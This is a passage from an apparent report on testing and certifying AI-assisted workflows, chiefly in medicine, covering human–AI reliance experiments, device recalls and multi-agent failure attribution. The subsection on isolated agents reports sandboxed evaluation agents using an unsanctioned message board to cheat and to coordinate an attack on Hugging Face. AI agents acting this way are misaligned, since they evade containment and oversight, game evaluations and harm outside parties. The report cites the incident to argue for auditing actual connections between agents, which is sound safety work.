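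That study also found that coordination does more harm than good once a single agent is already good at the task. Results from medicine fit this. In *Orchestrator multi-agent clinical decision support system for secondary headache diagnosis*, dividing the work helped reliably only when the prompts also included clinical guidelines, and it helped small and medium-sized models most. *Agentic systems in computational pathology*, a review, cites a benchmark in which clinical agents processed 10 to 100 times as much text for accuracy gains of 0.5% to 8.9%, none of which were statistically significant. As single models improve, more hospitals may find that removing a risky handover is the easiest way to deal with it.

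## Experiments with people who combine the outputs

Most medical AI passes its output to a person, such as a physician or the patient, who can correct the model's errors but can also discard its right answers. The models' scores alone therefore don't determine how well the workflow performs. Several experiments have measured the models alone, the people alone, and the two together.

### Patients who ask a chatbot

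*Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) tested a short chain that starts and ends with the patient. Three doctors wrote ten everyday scenarios, such as a sudden severe headache, and agreed on the right course of action for each, using a five-point scale from self-care to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors listed the conditions that might explain each scenario. Then 1,298 adults in the UK played the patients. Three groups talked to a language model, and a control group used whatever they normally would at home, mostly a search engine or the National Health Service website. Each group gave 600 responses.

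An answer counted as right if it named at least one condition on the doctors' list:

| | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone, with the full scenario | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
| Model, at some point in the conversation | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% |
| Participant's final answer | under 34.5% | under 34.5% | under 34.5% |

The first loss, about 26 points on average, comes from the handover between patient and model. The models kept about 0.72 of their tested accuracy, which is the handover factor $f$. Bean and colleagues read 30 of the conversations closely. In 16 of them, the participant's first message gave only part of the relevant information, and the participant mentioned further symptoms later in only seven of those 16. One participant with gallstones never told the model where the pain was, how bad it was or how often it came.

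Small differences in wording or content could also change the advice a participant received. Two participants described a terrible headache, a stiff neck and sensitivity to light, and only one of them mentioned that the headache had come on suddenly. GPT-4o told one to lie down in a dark room and the other to seek emergency care. The emergency advice was correct because the scenario was a bleed around the brain.

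The second loss, of at least 34 points, occurs after the model has mentioned a correct condition. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34.0% were correct. Participants' final answers contained an average of 1.33 conditions, of which 38.7% were correct. Participants therefore shortened the list but chose from it little better than chance. Some of this loss comes from the scoring, because a longer list has more chances to include a match, but a patient who has to act on the list also needs to choose well from it.

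The control group had 1.76 times higher odds of naming a relevant condition than the groups with a chatbot. All four groups chose the right course of action about 43% of the time. The models alone averaged only 56.3% on that question, so there was less accuracy to lose than in naming conditions.

### Tests that failed to predict the losses

Bean and colleagues tried two ways a developer might find such problems without recruiting 1,298 people. The first was to test the models on 236 questions about the scenarios' conditions from MedQA, a benchmark built from medical licensing exams. The models' scores were largely uncorrelated with participants' performance. In several cases, a model scored above 80% on the questions about a condition while fewer than 20% of its users got the matching scenario right.

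The second test replaced each participant with a language model that played a patient without medical knowledge. These simulated patients named a relevant condition in 60.7% of conversations, far more often than real people did. They also varied too little. For 26 of the 30 combinations of model and scenario, either all ten simulated patients chose the right course of action or none did. Scenarios that were hard for simulated patients to diagnose were no harder than others for real people, and the difficulty of choosing a course of action was only weakly related between the two groups.

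The simulation fails on the first premise as well as the fifth. Its patients saw the whole scenario and wrote like language models, so their messages were not representative inputs. *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (2026) calls the missing stage the "preformulation gap", the gap between what a patient notices and the ready-made case a benchmark supplies.

Bean and colleagues collected their data between August and October 2024, and all three models are now old. No one seems to have published a repeat with members of the public and current models. The closest recent evidence covers only part of the chain. *Patient Register Does Not Alter Clinical AI Diagnosis* (2026) gave eight models, including GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2, the same cases in different styles of patient speech, and found that style did not change the diagnosis. This makes it less likely that current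 models misdiagnose patients because of how they speak. But the researchers prepared the messages, so the result doesn't cover symptoms that patients never mention.

A newer model might reduce the first loss by asking better questions, as a doctor does when taking a history. Its effect on the second loss is harder to guess. Bean and colleagues expect newer models to do better on benchmarks but leave open whether people using those models would also do better.

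### Why no fixed rule for combining two opinions is safe

A physician who sees an AI's estimate has to combine it with their own. *A No Free Lunch Theorem for Human-AI Collaboration* (Peng, Garg and Kleinberg, 2024) proves that no simple and useful rule, such as trusting whoever is more confident, makes this safe, even when both parties judge their own uncertainty perfectly.

They consider yes-or-no questions and two or more calibrated predictors. A predictor is calibrated if, for example, 90% of the cases to which it gives a probability of 90% turn out to be positive. Alone, each predictor answers yes when its probability is above 50%. A combining rule $C$ takes the probabilities $p_1,\dots,p_n$ and returns yes or no, and it is reliable if in every possible setting $S$

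$$\text{accuracy}_C(S) \ge \min_i\, \text{accuracy}_i(S)$$

This only asks that the rule never do worse than the least accurate predictor. The theorem is that every reliable rule always follows the same predictor, except when another predictor gives a probability of exactly 0 or 1. (A predictor's own ties at 50% don't matter.)

Two invented hospitals show why. Each has 100 patients who may have a certain disease, and an AI and a physician each give every patient a probability of either 90% or 20%:

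| AI | Physician | Hospital A: patients (with disease) | Hospital B: patients (with disease) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 90% | 72 (72) | 76 (68) |
| 90% | 20% | 8 (0) | 4 (4) |
| 20% | 90% | 8 (0) | 4 (4) |
| 20% | 20% | 12 (4) | 16 (0) |

At both hospitals, the AI gives 80 patients a 90% chance of having the disease, and 72 of them have it. It gives the other 20 a 20% chance, and 4 of them have it. The AI is therefore calibrated, and it is correct for 88 of the 100 patients. The same is true of the physician, so testing the two separately would give identical results at both hospitals.

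Suppose the pair trusts whoever is more confident. A probability of 90% is further from 50% than one of 20%, so the pair diagnoses the disease in every patient they disagree about. They are right about 80 patients at hospital A and 92 at hospital B. Averaging the two probabilities gives 55% and leads to the same decisions. The opposite rule, diagnosing every disputed patient as healthy, is right about 96 patients at hospital A and 84 at hospital B. Each rule is more accurate than both parties at one hospital and less accurate than both at the other.

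Calibration doesn't help because it describes each party's cases as a whole. At hospital A, the AI's 90% estimate is accurate over all 80 patients who receive it, but none of the eight patients in that group whom the physician considers healthy has the disease. Only joint data show this, which is the third premise.

The exception for certainty suggests a division of labour in which one party makes the decisions and the other overrides only the mistakes it is certain about. For example, a physician could safely overrule a diagnosis of appendicitis in a patient who has already had their appendix removed. Being 95% sure is not enough, because that figure may not hold for the cases where the other party disagrees. Physicians are also sometimes certain but wrong, so someone would have to check how often their overrides are right.

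The theorem describes the worst case, which a hospital can avoid if it records both opinions and the eventual diagnosis for enough patients. It can then find out whether it resembles hospital A or hospital B and choose its rule accordingly. Peng and colleagues point out that successful methods for combining predictions rely either on data of this kind or on independent errors. A hospital can't assume that an AI and a physician who look at the same scan will make independent errors.

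### Better than the person, or better than both

"The AI helped" can mean that a person with the AI did better than the person alone, or that the pair did better than either alone. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, pooled 370 results from 106 experiments that measured the person, the AI and the pair. They compared performance using Hedges' $g$, the difference between two averages divided by the spread of the results. On average, pairs did considerably better than people alone ($g$ = 0.64), but worse than the better of the person or the AI alone ($g$ = −0.23, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.39 to −0.07).

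Luck in picking the better party could explain a small part of the deficit, but it could hardly explain why the result depended on which party was better. The pair did better than either party alone when people were better than the AI ($g$ = 0.46), but worse than the AI alone when the AI was better ($g$ = −0.54).

In one set of experiments with the same design and equally accurate AI, people and AI together did worse than the AI alone on one task and better than either alone on another. At spotting fake hotel reviews, the AI was right 73% of the time, people 55% and the two together 69%. At classifying birds, the AI was again right 73% of the time, but people alone reached 81% and the two together 90%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI.

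The kind of task mattered too. Pairs lost accuracy when choosing among fixed options ($g$ = −0.27) and may have gained when creating something, such as a text or an image ($g$ = 0.19). Only 34 results concerned creation, however, and the gain could be zero. Showing the AI's confidence or an explanation of its answer made no detectable difference on average. In more than 95% of the systems, the person made the final decision.

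The experiments were published between January 2020 and June 2023, so they give little direct evidence about people working with today's language models. They also varied widely, so an average over doctors, students and online workers doesn't predict the results at a particular hospital.

Many of the experiments may also have been unfair to people. In *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026) re-examined the 74 papers behind the analysis. The typical study had one session of about 30 cases, with no practice and no feedback on which answers were right. Where people received explanations but no feedback, human–AI pairs did worse than the better of the two alone ($g$ = −0.31). Where people received both, pairs tended to do better ($g$ = 0.30), although the uncertainty interval includes zero. None of the studies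 randomly assigned feedback, so other differences between them may be responsible. If feedback does help, it matters how soon a physician learns the outcome.

### Accepting wrong advice and rejecting right advice

A person can go wrong with an AI by over-reliance, which means accepting wrong advice, or by under-reliance, which means rejecting right advice. A little bookkeeping shows how the two determine whether the pair keeps up with the AI. Let $u$ be the share of cases that only the AI gets right at first, and $v$ the share that only the person gets right. The person adopts the AI's answer in a share $a$ of the first group and keeps their own in a share $s$ of the second. If nothing changes in the other cases, then

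$$\text{pair} - \text{AI} = s\,v - (1-a)\,u \qquad\quad \text{pair} - \text{person} = a\,u - (1-s)\,v$$

The pair beats the AI only if the person rescues more of its wrong answers than they throw away of its right ones.

In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026), 46 physicians answered questions about skin conditions, then saw an AI's answer with its sources and could revise their own. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6% over 736 decisions. The reported counts imply that the AI alone was right in 644 of these, or 87.5%. In 171 decisions only the AI was right, and the physicians adopted its answer in 110 and rejected it in 61. In 48 only the physician was right, and they kept their answer in 31. They also abandoned six correct answers that the AI had given too. They therefore finished 36 decisions behind the AI,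 losing 67 that it had right and gaining 31 that it had wrong. Physicians who always chose the correct answer when either they or the AI had it would have reached 94%.

This also suggests why pairs do worse than the AI alone when the AI is much better than the person. As the AI improves, the person has fewer errors to correct and more right answers to wrongly reject, so they have to accept more of its advice just for the pair to match the AI. But a person who accepts nearly all of the advice provides little check on it.

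Physicians were more likely to change their answers when they thought the sources displayed by the AI supported its answer, whether the AI was right or wrong. When the AI was right and the physician wrong, physicians adopted its answer 76.9% of the time if they thought a source supported it, and 34% if they thought none did. When the AI was wrong and the physician right, they kept their own answer in 23 of 25 cases without apparent support but only 8 of 23 with it. These counts are small, and the physicians judged the sources themselves, so the cases with apparent support may have been more confusing. Still, a hospital should not assume that showing sources lets physicians catch the errors that matter.

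In a trial with a newer model, clinicians more often relied on the AI too little than too much. Bentegeac, Le Guellec and colleagues (2026), in *Randomized Controlled Trial of Large Language Model–Assisted Diagnostic Accuracy in Nephrology*, gave 97 clinicians difficult kidney cases, with or without suggestions from GPT-5. Clinicians listed a correct diagnosis among their top three in 37.2% of cases without the AI and 57.5% with it, while GPT-5 alone did so in 77.1%. Clinicians corrected only 85 of the 178 wrong answers for which GPT-5 had the right one.

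Only one of 69 right answers became wrong after a wrong suggestion. The 69 appear to be all the answers that were right at first, including those where GPT-5 was also right. If so, the rate of over-reliance is higher among the answers where GPT-5 was wrong.

The trial also shows the value of a separate control group. Clinicians in the AI group were right in 25.4% of cases before they saw any suggestions, compared with 37.2% in the group that never had the AI. The AI group may have tried less hard because help was coming, or the groups may have differed by chance. The estimated gain from the AI would be 32 points if each clinician's first and final answers were compared, but it is 20 points when the two groups are compared.

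### How radiologists weigh an AI's probability

Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) found in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* that the same person can both under-rely and over-rely on AI. They asked 227 professional radiologists to estimate the probability of various conditions from chest X-rays, sometimes with an AI's probabilities, the patient's clinical history, or both. Most of these conditions have no definitive test, so the researchers judged accuracy against the combined opinion of five senior specialists.

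The AI was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists, yet showing them its probabilities did not improve their average accuracy. Their estimates did move towards the AI's. Giving them the clinical history, which the AI lacked, improved their average accuracy. The AI's probabilities made the radiologists more accurate when the AI was confident and less accurate when it was uncertain.

Agarwal and colleagues attribute this to two mistakes. Radiologists gave the AI's evidence too little weight compared with their own, and they treated the two as independent although both came from the same X-ray. The second mistake can make assistance harmful, but the first can't do so alone, because someone who gives good evidence too little weight still gains a little from it.

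Suppose a patient has a 50% chance of having a condition before anyone reads the X-ray, and a shadow on it makes the radiologist 70% sure that the condition is present. The AI also gives 70%, entirely because of the same shadow. The right answer is still 70%, because the AI has added no new evidence. A radiologist who treats the two judgments as independent multiplies the odds, $\tfrac{7}{3}\times\tfrac{7}{3}\approx 5.4$, and gets 84%. If the radiologist also gives the AI's evidence only half its proper weight, the odds are $(7/3)^{1.5}\approx 3.6$, or 78%. This radiologist underweights the AI in general but is still too confident in this case.

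*Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026) also found that people gave too little weight to AI advice, in an experiment where the advice was a recommendation rather than a number.

If radiologists can't learn to combine the evidence correctly, it may be best not to ask them to. Agarwal and colleagues used the AI's own prediction to calculate which cases should go to the AI alone, the radiologist alone, or the radiologist with the AI. Most cases went to either the AI or the radiologist alone. In an editorial published by the radiology society RSNA (2025), Pranav Rajpurkar and Eric Topol also argue for clearly separate roles. The gain in accuracy may be modest, though. *OmniMechanism Design for Human-AI Collaboration with Impressionable Minds* (2026) chose among the same three options for each case in part of this data. With no penalty for using the radiologist's time, this raised the score by only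 0.025, on a scale from 0 to 1, over using the best single option for every case.

When the sorting rule delegates a case to the AI alone, nobody is there to catch the AI's errors, so certifying the workflow requires measuring the AI's accuracy on those delegated cases specifically.

Experiments like these last for hours or days, while people may use a tool for years. *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis, 2026) followed 389 radiologists through 117,063 scans for blood clots in the lungs, in a hospital system that introduced an AI tool in stages. In the first year, radiologists rejected 30% of the clots the AI flagged. By the second year, they rejected 12%. They may have learned that the flags were usually right, or they may have stopped checking as carefully, but the data don't show which. Patient death rates stayed about the same.

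Acceptance of the AI's flags varied even more between radiologists than between years. After five years, some radiologists still rejected half of the flags while others accepted nearly all of them. The same software was therefore used in quite different workflows depending on who was on duty, and an average over all the radiologists would describe few of them well.

### Whether the doctor or the AI goes first

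In *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2026) tried to improve the handover between the AI and the clinician. They instructed a version of GPT-4 to assess each case separately from the clinician, then compare the two assessments and criticise each diagnosis. One group of clinicians saw the AI's opinion first, while the other wrote down their own answers and pasted them in before seeing the AI's. The 70 clinicians completed 254 written cases. Physicians marked the answers without knowing which group they came from.

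Clinicians scored 85% when the AI went first and 82% when it went second, compared with 75% using only ordinary references. The AI alone scored 87%. The differences among the 85%, 82% and 87% scores were not statistically significant. This is one of the better results for a clinician and AI working together. An earlier trial with the same cases and an unmodified chatbot found almost no benefit to physicians. Everett and colleagues credit their design for the improvement, but their participants were also more familiar with such tools. Only 8% had never used generative AI, compared with 32% in the earlier trial.

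The trial could reliably detect only differences of about ten points between the two orders, and the AI's own score came from 30 answers. The lack of a significant difference therefore doesn't establish that the pair performs the same as the AI alone or that the order is unimportant. On the final diagnosis and next steps, which matter most to the patient, clinicians scored 8.9 points higher when the AI went first.

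Having the clinician commit to an answer first keeps the AI from influencing it, but the clinician's answer can then influence the AI. In a sample of 58 cases, the AI's list contained all three of the clinician's diagnoses 3% of the time when the AI went first and 48% of the time when it had seen the clinician's answers, despite instructions to disregard them. A second opinion that repeats the first adds little, and the clinician may take the agreement as confirmation. Software could prevent this by withholding the clinician's answer until the AI has finished its own assessment.

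When the AI gave a second opinion, scores for the diagnosis and next steps rose in 52 cases but fell in 12. An average gain can hide such losses, so anyone certifying a workflow that can fail dangerously has to count them separately.

### What to test when a person comes last

The chest-pain certificate relied on a physician opening the full notes whenever the tool listed a heart attack. Suppose physicians do this for a share $r$ of the 200 patients whose summaries left out a decisive normal finding, and then always reach the right diagnosis. The workflow's accuracy is

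$$76\% + 20\%\times r$$

Physicians would have to open the notes 95% of the time to get back to the 95% accuracy that the tool scored on full notes. If they open them half the time, accuracy is 86%. A tester can measure $r$ only by giving physicians the tool's actual output under roughly their usual workload.

The people in the test should resemble the workflow's users, including in their skill and their experience with AI. They should also do everything those users will do. Patients testing a chatbot, for example, should decide for themselves what to tell it. If a workflow shows several warnings, the test should show them together, since people may respond differently to a combination than to each warning alone, as pilots have done with alarms.

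The tester needs to record the person's unaided answer, the AI's answer and the final answer. The unaided answers can come from a separate group that works without the AI, so that the AI doesn't affect them. Comparing these records with the correct answers gives the rates at which people adopt right advice and resist wrong advice.

Resistance to wrong advice takes the most cases to measure, because only cases where the AI is wrong and the person would have been right alone can be used. In the study by Chanda and colleagues, 48 of 736 decisions were of this kind. Estimating a resistance rate of about 65% to within ten percentage points takes around 88 such decisions, or roughly 1,350 decisions in all, and more if each physician contributes many of them. Testers can reduce the number of cases needed by planting errors. But participants may grow suspicious if errors become common, and planted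 errors may be easier to spot than the model's own.

When the whole workflow only has to meet an overall accuracy, the tester can skip the adoption and resistance rates and judge the final decisions directly, or follow patients to their outcomes as the mammography trials do. The rates become useful when part of the workflow changes. If a developer switches to a more accurate model, for example, the old rates give a first estimate of how the workflow will perform, but people may trust the new model differently. The radiologists' rejection rate fell by more than half in about a year, so a certificate that relies on people to catch errors needs a date for retesting them even if the software stays the same.

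## Records of failures in systems in use

Recalls, accident reports and logs of failed runs cover conditions that no experimenter arranged. One well-documented case is enough to prove that a kind of interaction occurs outside the laboratory. These records are much weaker evidence of how often it occurs, because they usually leave out the runs that went well and the failures that nobody noticed.

Many failures may go unnoticed. *MAESTRO* (2026), a test suite for systems of several AI agents, found that wrong runs often finish without any error signal. Suppose the chest-pain workflow gets 200 diagnoses wrong because normal findings are missing, and staff notice and report one in twenty. The hospital's log then has ten entries, and nobody can tell from the log alone whether the true number is ten or 200. It is also hard to tell from such a log whether a better step test would have caught the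 fault, because failure records seldom include what the testers did.

### Recalls of medical devices

Wallace and Kuhn (2001), in *Failure Modes in Medical Device Software*, analysed medical devices recalled in the US for software faults between 1983 and 1997. The devices included insulin pumps, heart monitors and anaesthesia machines. Of 383 recalls, 342 had enough information to classify the fault. Only 109 of those had enough detail to work out how many conditions had to hold at once for the failure to appear.

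A condition here is a particular setting, input or circumstance. One failure involved a single condition: a device displayed the wrong kind of warning whenever it had old electrodes. Another involved two conditions: a ventilator could fail when its altitude setting was 0 metres and it was delivering less than 2.2 litres per minute. The most complex failure needed four conditions: a pump could fail if it had given a demand dose, 31 days had passed, nobody had changed its time and its battery was charged.

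Only three of the 109 failures needed more than two conditions. Wallace and Kuhn did not publish how many of the others needed one condition and how many needed two, but a tutorial from SBA Research (2019) reports that 65% of all the failures needed only one, which leaves about 32% for two. Testing each device with every pair of settings would therefore have exposed about 97% of these faults. In *Software Fault Interactions and Implications for Software Testing* (2004), Kuhn, Wallace and Gallo compared the recalls with faults from several development projects and found that the faults that survived until release needed more common combinations than those found during development.

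The 97% figure is less certain than it looks. The other 233 classified recalls lacked the necessary detail, and many gave the cause only as "software error". Failures with complicated triggers are probably harder to describe, so they may be more common in that group. The share of all 342 recalls that needed more than two conditions could be anywhere from just under 1%, if none of the 233 did, to 69%, if all of them did. The upper figure is implausible, but the data do not exclude it. The recalls also involved no deaths or serious injuries, so the worst failures are missing. Nobody can calculate a failure rate from the counts without knowing how many devices were in use.

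The number of conditions also doesn't indicate how many components were involved. Kuhn, Wallace and Gallo class the loss of the Ariane 5 rocket as a one-condition failure, because a horizontal velocity higher than Ariane 4's was enough to trigger it. But the software that failed came from Ariane 4, where it had worked, so the cause was a mismatch between an old component and a new rocket. The chest-pain fault is a one-condition failure too, since any patient whose diagnosis depends on a normal finding will trigger it.

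The recall analysis suggests that end-to-end tests of a device need to combine only a few settings at a time. It offers no evidence that testing the components separately would have been enough. In fact, Wallace and Kuhn traced many of the logic faults, the largest class at 43%, to developers who misunderstood how functions interact. Some had not realised that the functions would interact at all, so the second premise did not hold in those cases.

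### Do the recalls tell us anything about free text?

Kuhn, Wallace and Gallo set two conditions on their argument for testing small combinations. Each variable should have few possible values, and the software's behaviour should not depend on complex sequences of events. A ventilator's altitude setting meets the first condition, but a patient summary written by a language model does not.

A tester can partly get round this by sorting summaries into classes. For troponin, the classes might be a normal result, an abnormal result and no result. Trying one patient from each class would expose the chest-pain fault, if somebody had thought of those classes in advance. The method also assumes that the workflow handles all members of a class the same way. In the experiment by Bean and colleagues, the two participants who described similar headaches got opposite advice. A tester who put their messages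 in one class and tried only one of them would have missed the difference.

The second condition fails whenever a model's answer depends on a long history, because the number of possible histories is enormous. Sinha and colleagues found that models made more mistakes when their earlier answers contained errors.

NIST's *Combinatorial Methods for Trust and Assurance* describes an "interaction rule" that a few factors are enough to trigger nearly all failures. The rule probably carries over to the parts of an AI workflow that exchange coded fields, such as a drug code or a refund amount. Relying on it for free text would be unwise, because the hard part there is listing the factors.

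### A catalogue of failures in teams of agents

*Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri, Pan and colleagues, 2025) catalogues failures from 1,642 logs of teams of language-model agents, which ran on seven software frameworks. Human experts helped develop a list of 14 kinds of failure, and a language model then used it to label all the logs. The 14 kinds fall into three categories: poor system design, misalignment between agents, and failure to verify the result.

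Misalignment between agents accounts for about 32% of the total, but 13.2 percentage points of that are cases in which an agent's action does not match its own reasoning, which is a fault within one agent. Excluding these cases leaves about 19%.

The percentages for the 14 kinds add up to 100%, so both figures appear to be shares of all the failure labels rather than of failed runs. A run with three kinds of failure would count three times. The figures also depend on the models, which are now old, and on how the experts defined the categories.

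The 19% could easily understate interaction failures, because the other two categories also contain some. An undetected error usually involves one agent making a mistake and another missing it. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes a pipeline in which later stages committed to a confident probability without checking that the evidence from earlier stages had any substance. The catalogue's categories would make this a verification failure, but it happened at a handover between stages. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) adds that interactions can change how often an agent's existing failures occur, which no label in a log would show.

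The catalogue establishes that failures between agents occur in many systems and take several forms, but it can't show how many of the agents would have passed if tested individually.

### Tracing a failure to a step

To judge whether a better step test would have helped, someone first has to find the step that failed. In *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025) collected 184 failures from 127 multi-agent systems answering questions from two benchmarks, and asked three experts to name the agent and step responsible for each failure. The experts took 84 hours in total, and each was unsure about 15% to 30% of their own annotations.

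The experts were looking for the "decisive error". Let $Z(\tau)$ be 1 if a run $\tau$ fails and 0 if it succeeds. Let $\tau^{(i,t)}$ be the same run with agent $i$'s mistake at step $t$ corrected and the later actions adjusted to fit. The mistake is decisive if

$$Z(\tau)=1 \quad\text{and}\quad Z(\tau^{(i,t)})=0$$

When a run has several decisive errors, the earliest one counts as the cause.

This definition works badly for failures caused by interactions between steps. In the chest-pain workflow, the diagnosis would be correct if the summary included the normal troponin result, or if the diagnosis tool requested the full notes when it found a blank. If both omissions count as mistakes, the rule assigns the failure to the summariser because its step comes first, even though it worked as designed. A tally made this way would contain no interaction effects, because every failure is assigned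 to a single agent.

Zhang and colleagues then tested whether language models could do the experts' job. The best method for finding the agent, which gave a model the whole log at once, was right 53.5% of the time. The best method for finding the step, which went through the log one step at a time, was right 14.2% of the time. By their figures, averaged in the same way, random guessing would be right about 21% of the time for the agent and 12% for the step. On the longest logs, of 93 to 130 steps, every method missed almost all of the decisive steps.

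The methods' results were more reliable when totaled than when taken individually. For the one system with enough logs to compare, every method correctly identified the agent that caused the most failures. That may be enough for a developer who only wants to know which agent to improve first.

Newer models do better, but not well enough to rely on for individual cases. In *DeFA* (2026), three newer models using the step-by-step method found the exact step in 22% to 27% of cases. They came within three steps in about 60%, but many of the logs have ten steps or fewer, so a guess near the middle would often come that close. *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) reports the best step accuracy of the methods it compares, but still finds the step much harder to identify than the agent.

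Part of the difficulty may be that many failures don't have a single cause. *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (In, Kim and colleagues, 2026) reports that three experts, asked to mark every faulty step in 289 logs, differed in up to about 60% of cases. For example, one expert might expect an agent to search the web first, while another would accept starting with code. Models asked the same question several times gave answers that covered many of the causes the experts had named. The paper concludes that earlier benchmarks underrated models by accepting only one answer.

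That may be fair to the models, but it also means that any count of interaction failures will depend on who does the labelling. Other experts agreed more closely in *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (2026), where three annotators with complete logs reached an agreement score of 0.72 on the agent and 0.64 on the step before they discussed the cases. A score of 1 is perfect agreement, and 0 is the agreement expected by chance.

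Researchers can avoid the ambiguity by creating the failures themselves. *Who&When Pro*, a benchmark that *ReCast* (2026) describes, has 12,326 failed runs, each made by inserting an error into a successful run and kept only if the outcome changed to failure. The cause is known, but the method excludes the failures that matter most here, in which every step works as designed. It can also leave clues to where the error is. *Auditing Failure Attribution* (2026) found that for one agent system in the benchmark, choosing the last step with any written reasoning located the error 99.7% of the time.

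### The Boeing 737 MAX

Accident investigators usually have far more evidence than a log provides. After two crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX, the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) published *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019), which compares what the pilots had faced with what Boeing had tested.

The aircraft had a software function called MCAS, which adjusted the tail to push the nose down when a sensor showed the aircraft meeting the air at too steep an angle. In the version Boeing first delivered, a high reading from just one of the two sensors could activate MCAS. Pilots could stop or reverse the movement with switches on the control wheel, but if the high reading persisted, MCAS acted again five seconds later.

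Boeing had considered that MCAS might activate when it should not. It tested this in a simulator by moving the tail surface as MCAS would and assessing how pilots responded. The pilots could see a wheel turning beside them and the nose dropping, and feel the control column getting heavier. Boeing assumed that pilots would recognise the problem and counter it immediately, and that if it continued they would follow an existing procedure for switching off the electric controls of the tail surface. US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) guidance permitted these assumptions. Boeing therefore rated the hazard "major", two levels below "catastrophic", and this rating determined which safety requirements the design had to meet.

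Boeing's simulator test moved the tail surface directly, without simulating what might cause MCAS to activate. In the crashes of Lion Air flight 610 in October 2018 and Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 in March 2019, which killed all 346 people on board, MCAS activated because of a false reading from one sensor. The false reading also set off the stick shaker, which vibrates the control column to warn of a stall, and made the captain's airspeed and altitude readings disagree with the first officer's. The pilots on both flights had to deal with these warnings together, and none of them occurred in the simulator test.

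A different crew had the same sensor fault on the Lion Air aircraft's previous flight. They switched off the electric controls, switched them back on, saw the problem return, switched them off again, and landed safely. The crew on the accident flight countered MCAS more than 20 times with the switches on the control wheel. The Ethiopian crew apparently turned the electric controls off, but the aircraft was still out of balance and they had to keep pulling on the column. The controls appear to have been on again shortly before the crash. The NTSB found that the three crews responded in different ways and that none responded as Boeing had assumed.

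In this report's terms, Boeing gave the combiner a step test with unrepresentative inputs, so the first premise failed, which made the fifth fail too. One fault reached the pilots through both the aircraft's movement and the alarms. Testing separately how pilots handle each would still not have measured how they handle both together. The sensor's connections to MCAS and to the alarms were part of the design, so this was what Rushby calls unanticipated behaviour along a known pathway.

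The NTSB could identify what the testers had left out because it had both Boeing's safety analysis and the flight data. But it could not prove that a fuller simulator test would have prevented the crashes, because it was working from preliminary accident reports and pilots who expect trouble in a simulator might have coped. A test that started with a false sensor reading would at least have exposed the pilots to the alarms that such a reading sets off. The NTSB recommended that safety assessments consider every alert that might accompany a failure, and that the FAA develop better methods for checking assumptions about pilots. It also pointed to a similar problem in the loss of Air France flight 447 in 2009, when a succession of failure messages did not help the crew diagnose blocked airspeed probes.

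A hospital could repeat Boeing's mistake on a small scale. Suppose a tester removes one troponin result from a summary and finds that physicians open the full notes 95% of the time. In use, the result might be missing because the laboratory system is down, in which case every patient in the department would be missing results and each screen would show a warning. The 95% figure would be of little use in predicting what physicians do in that situation.

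### Agents that were supposed to be isolated

In July 2026, AI agents in an OpenAI cybersecurity evaluation communicated through a pathway that was not in the design. Each agent worked in its own sandbox, a restricted computing environment meant to keep it apart from the others. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that the agents used a shared message board that nobody had sanctioned, and coordinated an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, which evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, an AI safety group. According to Greenblatt's (2026) summary of the findings, about 1,200 agents used the board to help each other cheat, and 700 of them joined the attack.

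A diagram of the evaluation would have shown no arrows between these agents, but the message board in effect created many handovers between them that nobody had examined. The second premise was therefore false. No test of one agent alone, however thorough, would have revealed what the agents did with each other's help.

The channel also undermines the statistics of an evaluation. The rule that 299 clean runs support a claim of 99% reliability assumes the runs are independent. If agents share what they learn, one agent's discovery can change the results of hundreds of other runs. More runs may then add very little evidence, and the score no longer measures what a single agent can do.

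These agents were not steps in a workflow, and a hospital's summariser has much less opportunity to find such a channel. A single incident cannot establish how often this happens, but it shows that a plan to keep agents separate is not evidence that they are separate. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports that researchers think better security controls alone will not prevent similar incidents as agents become more capable. Whoever certifies a workflow of capable agents therefore needs to compare the diagram with records of what each step actually reads and writes. If the records show a connection missing from the diagram, the step tests do not support the certificate until somebody has examined that connection.

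## Clinical trials of whole care pathways

A clinical trial can expose a harmful connection between two steps even if nobody thought to look for it, because the trial measures what happens to patients. Trials are slow and expensive, so researchers usually leave them until last. They first run an algorithm alone on stored cases with known outcomes, then compare clinicians' decisions with and without it, usually on selected cases, and finally treat patients under the new pathway.

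### What each stage can examine

Running the algorithm on stored cases is a step test. It supports the first premise, that the inputs are representative, only if the stored cases resemble those in the clinic. In *Can artificial intelligence reduce the interval cancer rate in mammography screening?*, Lång, Hofvind and colleagues (2021) ran an AI system on the earlier mammograms of 429 women whose breast cancer was found between screening rounds. Two radiologists then judged whether the AI had marked the right place. Such a test can show how many cancers the AI might have caught, but not how many of the women a radiologist would have called back after seeing the AI's mark.

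A reader study adds the combiner, so it tests the fifth premise. It also tests the third, because it can show whether the reader and the algorithm miss the same cases. But the readers know they are in a study, and nobody's treatment depends on their answers. Disease is also usually far more common among the study cases than among those seen on a normal working day.

A trial tests all five premises together. As with any end-to-end test, a good result doesn't prove that every premise held, and researchers can't tell from a bad result which ones failed. How well a trial tests the fourth premise depends on what it measures. If it counts cancers found, someone still has to argue that finding them helps the women who have them.

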